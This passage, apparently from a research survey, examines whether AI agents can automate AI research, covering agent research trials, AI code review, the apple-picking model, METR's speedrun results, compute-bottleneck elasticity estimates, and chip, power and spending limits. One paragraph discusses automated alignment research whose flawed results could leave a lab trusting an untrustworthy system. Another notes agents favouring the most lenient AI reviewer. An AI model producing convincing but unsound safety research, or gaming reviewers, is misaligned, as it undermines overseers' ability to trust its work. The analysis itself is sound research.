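A whole research project requires many such choices. Some developers have tested agents on whole projects by sending AI-written papers to peer review. The company Sakana submitted three manuscripts from its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at a 2025 machine learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that results like this are weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review also depends partly on chance. When the NeurIPS conference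 sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for inference and further money for chips. An author from each submission then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

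The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

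The agents failed at interpreting results and deciding what to do next. In the project on personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests on artificial data, then spent most of the remaining time writing a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent went back to looking for a new approach, although each had used less than half of its inference budget.

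Agents seem to have trouble judging how much they can still do in the time left. Kirgis and colleagues point to a similar problem on PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models within a fixed time. According to its leaderboard, a person had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

A different agent system might have avoided these failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's coding software. This agent found a suitable real-world dataset, while the first had largely worked without one. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, tested its ideas on too little data, as the first agent had, and produced nothing new.

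Two papers are limited evidence, and their low scores may partly reflect how the evaluation was run. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of the team's core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Still, the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, so bias probably isn't the main reason for the low scores.

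A more important question is whether a lab needs agents to do open-ended research at all. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier progress depends on such research and how much on improving well-defined scores. If Anthropic is right that progress is mostly incremental, agents could speed up a lab a great deal even if they could never get a paper into NeurIPS. But the work they couldn't do would still limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law, unless the lab could do without that work.

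### Reviewing the work

The volume of agents' output alone can make review a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer's code used to need one hour of review a day. If the engineer now produces eight times as much code, as engineers at Anthropic do, reviewing it at the same speed takes a full working day. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

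Anthropic has responded by automating part of the reviewing. Claude now checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had always done these checks, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so an AI reviewer clearly adds something. But the estimate doesn't cover the bugs that human reviewers did catch, and a lab would need to know how many of those Claude would miss before it could stop using human reviewers.

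Research papers are harder to review than code because no test shows whether a conclusion matters. The research agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could send drafts to another AI agent and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The research agents responded by adding caveats or making smaller claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

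If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, a lab could use those judgements to train better AI researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers the AI reviewed were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A better test would check whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

A lab could also remove the bottleneck by reviewing less. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, in research on making AI safe, this could leave the lab confident in a system that it should not trust. Much of that research is hard to supervise, so its results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if the AI is not deceptive. It could also happen in research on capabilities,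 although a lab would often discover the problem when the next training run did worse than expected.

### The apple-picking model

Agents that lack judgement can still make real discoveries, but there may be some they can't make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person. The robot may find apples that people missed, but it can't reach the top of the tree, however long it works.

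In their model, the share of possible improvements still undiscovered is

$$h\,e^{-v_H x_H - v_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-v_H x_H}$$

where $h$ is the share within the agent's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $v_H$ and $v_A$ are how fast each finds improvements per dollar. Agents appear only in the first term. No amount of spending on agents can reduce the second, which stands for the apples at the top.

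The table shows a case in which agents can reach half of the improvements and find ten times as many of those per dollar as people do. The figures are illustrative ($v_H$ is 1 per million dollars and $v_A$ is 10).

| Amount spent | Improvements left if only agents work | Improvements left if only people work |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 68% | 90% |
| $200,000 | 57% | 82% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 61% |
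| $700,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $1 million | 50% | 37% |
| $2 million | 50% | 14% |

Agents lead at first, then stall, and people catch up at a budget of about $700,000. In this example, a lab with $1 million would do best to spend about $220,000 on agents and the rest on people. Past that point, another dollar spent on agents yields no more than a dollar spent on people.

People then make progress at the same proportional rate as before, but from a better starting point, so the agents have brought a one-time jump instead of a lasting acceleration. Running the same agent for twice as long also adds less than hiring a second person, because the easy improvements are already gone. Cunningham and Shetty are vague about the size of the jump. In one place they value an agent's work on a frontier algorithm, as of March 2026, at about a week of professional labour, and in another at around a month.

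The kinds of improvement agents have found fit the model fairly well. In an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by around 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself, but they were mostly adjustments to settings. By contrast, a human contributor to a public contest for fast training invented a new optimiser, Muon. It cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train much larger models. Two AI-assisted entries in the same contest brought gains of about 1% each.

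The model is harder to test than it looks, because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as any improvement that an agent can find, so a new discovery by an agent never counts against it. The shape of the curve can count against it, since the model predicts that an agent's progress will level off while a person's continues.

### What $10,000 of agent work bought

METR examined that curve in the same contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. Agents would achieve more than people on any smaller budget, and less on a larger one. METR estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour, based largely on interviews with two leading contributors.

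METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for inference and chips, with each model starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 60% of that speed-up was worth adopting and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

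The dollar figures depend heavily on what human work costs. If a 1% improvement by people cost only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR tested agents working alone, so even agents with a low horizon could greatly help the people who work with them.

The curves support a milder version of the apple-picking model. The older AI models stalled early, as it predicts, but the newest ones kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of the budget brought a roughly similar gain, so the return on each extra dollar fell steeply but didn't hit the hard ceiling in the table. Each AI model had only one run, and the starting record already included some improvements made by AI, which would have left fewer easy ones to find.

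In this model, AI progress can sustain itself only if each generation finds enough new improvements to build a successor that improves by even more. Cunningham and Shetty express this condition using METR's time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon must let agents find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered. They expect fewer within agents' reach in pretraining than in the tools and instructions around a finished model, where ideas are cheaper to test.

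## Whether experiments are limited by compute

In Karpathy's experiment, about 680 of the agent's 700 changes didn't help, and the agent had to run them to find out, which took up chips. If a lab gained a million automated researchers but no new chips, most of them might wait for the same machines. Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, although it doesn't convince him (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, 2025).

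Researchers who are short of compute can partly make up for it by thinking harder about which ideas to test, designing more informative experiments, and stopping bad runs early. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

### More researchers, same chips

Economists usually model this with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it is

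$$R = \left[\alpha E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $R$ is research effort, $E$ is experimental compute, $L$ is labour (human or automated), $\alpha$ is the weight of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $R = E^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$.

If the two weights are equal, the lab keeps its compute at 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.7, the power on each input is about −0.43. As $L$ grows, $L^{-0.43}$ shrinks towards zero and $R$ approaches $0.5^{-2.33}$, or about 5, so adding researchers can't raise research effort beyond that. Davidson rounds the power to −0.4, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.71 and a cap of about 5.7. If $\sigma$ is 1, there is no cap, and a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

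| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5.0 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times | None |

Davidson weights labour and compute equally for simplicity, which may overstate the gain from extra labour. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's baseline, the cap on that gain at an elasticity of 0.7 drops from 5 to 2.6, and at an elasticity of 1 a thousandfold rise in labour brings only a tenfold gain.

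The 0.7 figure comes from a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to argue that a software-driven acceleration could fade after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Its researchers knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, but noted that inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy.

Davidson wasn't sure where "less than tenfold" came from, but the formula can produce it. If 1% more labour adds s% to research effort, a fully automated lab accelerates only while r times s exceeds one. With equal weights, s starts at 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.7, it falls to 0.27 once labour has grown tenfold, and to 0.05 after a thousandfold rise. If r were 2.5, the acceleration would end when labour had grown only about 2.6-fold at that elasticity, or about 7.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.83.

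Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what explosive growth would require in the long run if AI could replace human researchers perfectly and the lab's compute stayed fixed. In the notation used so far, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | What explosive growth requires |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find |
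| Exactly 1 | r > 1/(1 − α), which is r > 3 if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
| Above 1 | r > 1 |

They find the condition in the first row fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. So if the elasticity is below one and efficiency gains don't reduce the compute that experiments need, a fixed stock of chips eventually stops the acceleration, however good the automated researchers are.

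### Two estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each lab gets its research done as cheaply as it can, so that it shifts its spending when one input becomes cheaper than the other. The amount of shifting reveals the elasticity:

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

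where $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A lab with an elasticity of 1 will then use twice as much compute per researcher. With an elasticity near zero, it will hardly change the ratio, because extra compute is of little use without extra people.

The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages over those years, and the amount labs bought per employee rose more than proportionally, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

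The second version of the model measures compute by the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its frontier model:

$$N = x\,\frac{E}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the compute used to train the frontier model, and $x$ is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from tests a thousandth of the size, $x$ is 1,000. Training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as we would expect if researchers were of little use without such experiments. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

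Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and prices:

| Data | Elasticity using raw compute | Elasticity using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. The estimate of 0.89 is an exception because it falls below one, although its margin of error includes one. With equal weights, it would cap research effort at about 325 times its starting level, which still leaves room for a large acceleration.

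The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts didn't separate researchers from other staff, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job adverts and sites such as Glassdoor. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. The number of frontier experiments is then the same for every lab in every year, apart from the unknown $x$, and the second estimate depends entirely on how headcounts changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

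They also argue against the raw-compute model. If it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so errors in one carry over to the other and could cause such a change by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and the two estimates are mainly useful for showing what the answer depends on.

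### Whether tests have to grow with the model

The two models differ over whether useful experiments must get larger as the frontier model does. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of experimental compute and its frontier training run takes 100 units, so it could run 10 tests at full size. If its researchers then double algorithmic efficiency, they can train an equally capable model with 50 units, so the lab can run 20 tests at that level of capability.

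Davidson argues that this undermines the whole objection, since the input that matters is the number of experiments, which efficiency gains increase. Forethought made a similar point in its earlier report, noting that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. In the production function, doubling both researchers and experiments doubles research effort whatever the elasticity. If every efficiency gain raised both inputs equally, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration would again be r > 1, even with an elasticity near zero.

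But a lab normally uses its efficiency gains to build a better model. If it still uses 100 units on the next frontier run, a test at that size also needs 100 units, and the lab can again run only ten tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that efficiency therefore cancels out of their ratio, because it raises what research compute and training compute can do by the same proportion. Epoch AI also warned that software progress elsewhere might not reduce the compute needed for experiments by much.

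One of Davidson's two replies is that researchers may not need tests near the frontier, because they could learn to extrapolate from runs that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the lab's chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant $x$ makes no difference to the conditions for an explosion, so extrapolation helps only if it keeps improving. It could keep improving if AI researchers become better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. But there is evidence that some gains depend on scale, which makes extrapolation harder because a small test can miss an improvement that helps only in a large run.

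His other reply is that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in training compute since 2010, compared with about 3.3 times a year for the stock of chips. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs the chips could support falls by roughly a quarter each year.

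This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which a fall in experiments would have slowed research no matter how many people the labs hired. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of, say, 0.7, because the labs were hiring quickly and the extra researchers could have made up for part of the shortage. Companies also own a growing share of large computing clusters, so experiments may have fallen less at the leading labs than worldwide.

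A lab with a fixed supply of chips could also hold its models at the same capability for a while, train them with less and less compute, and use the freed compute for more experiments. It could then use the accumulated efficiency gains to train one much better model. Until then, its automated researchers would grow in number but not in capability.

### Is a fivefold cap plausible?

Davidson argues more broadly that estimates from manufacturing tell us little about AI research. He reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which with equal weights would put the cap between about 2 and 100. In the studies behind these figures, labour per unit of capital often changes by only a factor of two or so, whereas automated research could raise it a millionfold. The studies also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites,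 eight AI researchers estimated how much AI progress would speed up if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median estimate was a factor of six.

Long-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution tend to be higher than short-run ones. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to reorganise around abundant labour, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. They could also switch to work that needs few large experiments, such as improving scaffolds or generating data. In a production function with a low elasticity, the scarcest input limits output, but a lab with several routes to better AI can still make progress if at least one of them isn't short of compute.

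Davidson also thinks the cap is too low. At an elasticity of 0.7, even trillions of researchers far more capable than any person could make research only about five times as fast with today's chips. He finds any cap below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited labour. He therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

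The formula also looks odd when we reduce the number of researchers. With the same chips and a tenth of its researchers, the lab in the first table would work at 24% of its present speed if the elasticity is 0.7. Its last tenfold increase in staff would therefore have sped up research about fourfold, while all future increases combined could add no more than another fivefold. If labour and compute are complements, we should expect to find a lab near the point where extra researchers stop helping, because it chooses its staff and chips together and has little reason to keep hiring once another researcher adds much less than the same money spent on chips. The apparent coincidence that labs are at this point now is therefore weak evidence against a low cap.

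Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers to imagine a company with abundant AI workers who could do anything a person can do at a computer, but 30 times faster. The researchers saw compute for experiments as a likely bottleneck, but thought that AI workers could get much more out of each experiment. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times and were highly uncertain. The scenario gave the company enough extra compute to run its AI workers. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to take that compute from experiments or other uses, so its speed-up would probably be smaller.

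Davidson expects compute to matter little during the first 10- to 1,000-fold increase in labour, but a great deal once labour has grown 100,000-fold. The first claim seems too optimistic given his own figures. With a thousandfold rise in labour, the first table gives a 32-fold gain at an elasticity of 1 but only a tenfold gain at 0.83. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Even a much smaller acceleration could compress years of progress into months.

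### How labs divide their chips

The labs' spending shows how much they value experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs for the models it released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million. That window starts a quarter late because models come out some time after they are trained. The $5 billion figure comes from press reports of numbers OpenAI had shown to investors, including projections for the last quarter. To estimate the training cost of GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, Epoch assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

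Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether other companies show the same pattern. They used the documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The table also includes Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers recorded chip time directly. The Olmo 3 figures come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), by Jacob Morrison, Noah Smith and Emma Strubell.

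| Developer or model | Total research and development compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours, excluding data generation | 18% |

The money that didn't go to final runs paid for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. The dollar figures may overstate how much computation goes into research, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job. The MiniMax share is especially uncertain because about 40% of the company's final training cost comes from a rough estimate for one video model. Even so, all four cases support the same conclusion, and the Olmo 3 case doesn't rely on outside cost estimates.

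They also undermine Whitfill and Wu's assumption that other research and development used a third as much compute as final runs. If final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, other research and development used roughly nine times as much. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect their elasticities, but nobody knows whether this one stayed the same.

A large budget for experiments shows that extra compute is valuable today, when human labour is scarce and expensive, but it doesn't show whether researchers could manage with a smaller one. A lab with a million automated researchers might find ways to use far fewer chips for each discovery, or it might find that every researcher could use more chips.

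The size of individual experiments is more informative than the total compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute behind Moshi, a speech model. Runs that each used more than five years of chip time made up 43% of its pretraining compute, and no other phase had runs that large. In post-training, 60% of the compute went to runs that each used less than one year of chip time. If frontier labs are similar, a chip shortage would hold back pretraining research more than post-training research, where a lab can test many ideas with the compute needed for one large run.

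New kinds of model may also need more experiments. The final run took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the part of Moshi and the phase of its training. The share was much higher for the language model, the most standard part, than for the others. Automated researchers who worked on new designs instead of refining known ones might therefore use up their compute faster.

All these figures predate the recent spread of research agents, and budgets have grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Labs now also have to choose whether to use a chip to run an experiment or an AI researcher.

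### Experiments that could settle the matter

A lab could measure the elasticity by randomly giving some teams more researchers, others more compute, and others more of both, then comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment but note that it would be expensive. Random assignment would avoid a problem in the historical data, where labs with better ideas may have attracted both more people and more chips.

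The changes would have to be large. The table shows what the production function with equal weights predicts if a team gets more labour but no more compute.

| Increase in labour | Elasticity of 0.7 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 times | 1.41 times | 1.47 times |
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times | 35 times |

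Doubling the size of each team would hardly distinguish a hard limit from no limit, since research output varies by much more than a few per cent for other reasons. A hundredfold increase would distinguish them, but no lab can give a team a hundred times as many human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in the experiment. A lab could then give one group of agents a hundred times as much working time as another, with the same chips for running tests. The results would apply only to what current agents can do, so the lab would need to repeat the experiment as agents improve.

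A survey of research managers would be cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues would ask them how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. The answers would show how much each input matters now, which would help to set the weights in the formula. But as the table shows, even accurate answers about doubling would reveal little about the elasticity. The survey should also cover tenfold and hundredfold increases, although managers have no experience of these and would have to guess.

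The interviews Forethought published offer a way to make those guesses more careful. The interviewers asked each researcher to recall a real project that had lasted at least a month, then to estimate how much faster it would have gone with abundant AI labour. A manager could go through such a project step by step, separating the time people spent thinking and coding from the time they spent waiting for results.

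These methods would show whether experiments have to grow with the frontier model only if the lab also varied the size of the model. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes checking how well algorithms found in small training runs carry over to large ones. A lab could combine this with the allocation experiment by giving similar groups of agents the same number of chips, asking each group to improve a model of a different size, and then testing all their discoveries on a much larger model. If the groups working on small models found as many changes that helped the large model as the other groups did, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress much less.

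## How chips, power and money limit growth

Labs keep adding to their stock of chips as fast as factories, electricity supplies and investors allow, so a slowdown in any of these would hurt even a lab with excellent automated researchers.

### From the factory to the data centre

Before a chip can be used for research, a factory has to make the processor, packaging has to join it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a data centre has to house and power it. To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

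Chip supply is growing quickly, but more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI puts the rate for 2023, when the H100 was new, at roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The total stock of computing power has grown faster than sales, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will fall towards that rate.

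Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock of AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. TSMC's US expansion began operating in 2025, though the supply of these chips still depends on how fast TSMC can add capacity.

Chip supply can still jump. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. This three-month output from one supplier equals about 12% of the stock in the AI Index. But a single quarter in which a new generation arrives is weak evidence of the trend.

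Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write data in memory, has grown faster than computing power. A running model must repeatedly read its weights from memory, so bandwidth often limits how much text it can produce. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. This probably helps explain why, as Epoch AI reported in November 2026, hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A lab's automated workforce could therefore grow faster than we would expect from chip sales, even without better software.

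Electricity supply is harder to expand at that pace. AI data centres can draw 29.6 gigawatts, which Stanford HAI compares with New York state's peak demand. The chips account for only part of this. Those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw just over 10 gigawatts, excluding the power used by the rest of the servers and the buildings. As of July 2026, the largest site known to Epoch AI was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. It had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, or roughly 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, raising the world's stock of H100-equivalents 2.5-fold in one year would take about 40 gigawatts of new capacity, more than New York state's peak demand. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the true figure would be lower, but utilities would still have to add a great deal of power within the year.

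The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI site, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in five and a half months. So construction can take months rather than years when a developer already has the land, power and chips.

Developers can't always get permission to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over three years came to $85 billion. This is small compared with the industry's total spending, and some of the developers may have built elsewhere. Opposition would matter more if it spread to the few places with spare power.

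Growth rates don't show which stage is slowest, because a shortage at one stage holds down the figures for all the others. If data centres ran short of power, for example, companies would eventually order fewer chips, and chip supply would look like the problem. Unused stock is a better clue. Chips waiting in warehouses point to a shortage of power or buildings, while empty halls with power point to a shortage of chips. Epoch's memory and chip figures count shipments, and Epoch warns that chips go into use after a lag and that some may never be used. It is safest to assume that chips, memory, power and sites all have to grow together, and that a lab short of one can't make up for it with more of the others.

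### Training runs have outgrown the supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. That is twice the yearly growth factor for new chip capacity. Labs have managed this by making each training run longer and giving it a larger share of the available chips, and neither can continue indefinitely.

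New Carlisle, the biggest site of mid-2026, had room for roughly one more year of growth in the size of training runs at the past rate. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieved 40% of that, New Carlisle could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three weeks, and a 100-day run there would be about five times as large.

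A lab can also take a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world total in the AI Index, and that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If OpenAI's compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach 100% in a little over three years. Long before that, it would have to outbid its rivals and every company that uses chips to serve customers.

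Once these reserves run out, training compute can grow only as fast as chip supply. Epoch notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that greatly speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

### How long the money can last

New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 for each H100-equivalent. The companies that pay for such sites are mostly hyperscalers, which run the world's largest networks of data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

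So far these companies have paid for much of the build-out from their operating cash flow, but that may be ending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the same five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw down their savings. They could do so for years if lenders and shareholders expect AI to be profitable, but the growth of compute would then depend on investors' expectations.

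Even willing investors can't keep raising spending faster than the economy grows. Cunningham and colleagues say we might "run out of GDP" if productivity doesn't grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. They cite forthcoming work by one of their co-authors, Basil Halperin.

For a rough idea of the timing, suppose that spending starts at $1 trillion a year, that companies buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year, and that its price falls by 30% a year, a rate chosen for illustration. Spending then grows 1.75-fold a year.

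| Years from now | AI capital spending per year | Share of a $120 trillion world economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2 | $3 trillion | 2.6% |
| 4 | $9 trillion | 8% |
| 6 | $29 trillion | 24% |

Investors seem very unlikely to fund the spending in the last row unless AI is already making the economy much larger. But compute would keep growing even if spending hit a ceiling. If AI spending stayed at a constant share of an economy growing 3% a year, the same falling prices would let companies buy about 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

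### What a better algorithm relieves

Some of these limits restrict how much compute a lab can have, and others restrict how fast that amount can grow. For example, a grid connection that can't carry any more power limits how much compute a site can run. If a lab there doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it gains as much as it would from a second site.

Chip supply limits growth because, although more chips arrive every quarter, the number can rise only so fast. Doubling efficiency still helps as much as about nine months of growth in chip sales at the current rate. But it doesn't speed up chip production, so the lab needs one such discovery after another to keep its training ahead of the chip supply.

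Whether it can make them depends on whether research slows when compute growth slows. The table shows how fast effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow in two simple cases. In the first, software efficiency triples every year regardless of how fast compute grows. In the second, research effort grows only as fast as compute, and r is 1.

| Yearly growth in compute | Effective compute, if software keeps improving threefold a year | Effective compute, if software slows with compute |
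|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 9.9 times | 10.9 times |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 2.3 times |
| None | 3 times | No growth |

The two cases look different only when growth in the supply of chips slows, so the years of rapid growth provide little evidence about which one is right.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

The right-hand column is close to the case that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out for METR's time horizons. They start from two regularities. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons grew at a steady exponential rate, and so did the compute used for research and training. They then assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute and that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. After a short adjustment, this gives

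$$g_H = \eta\,(1+r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

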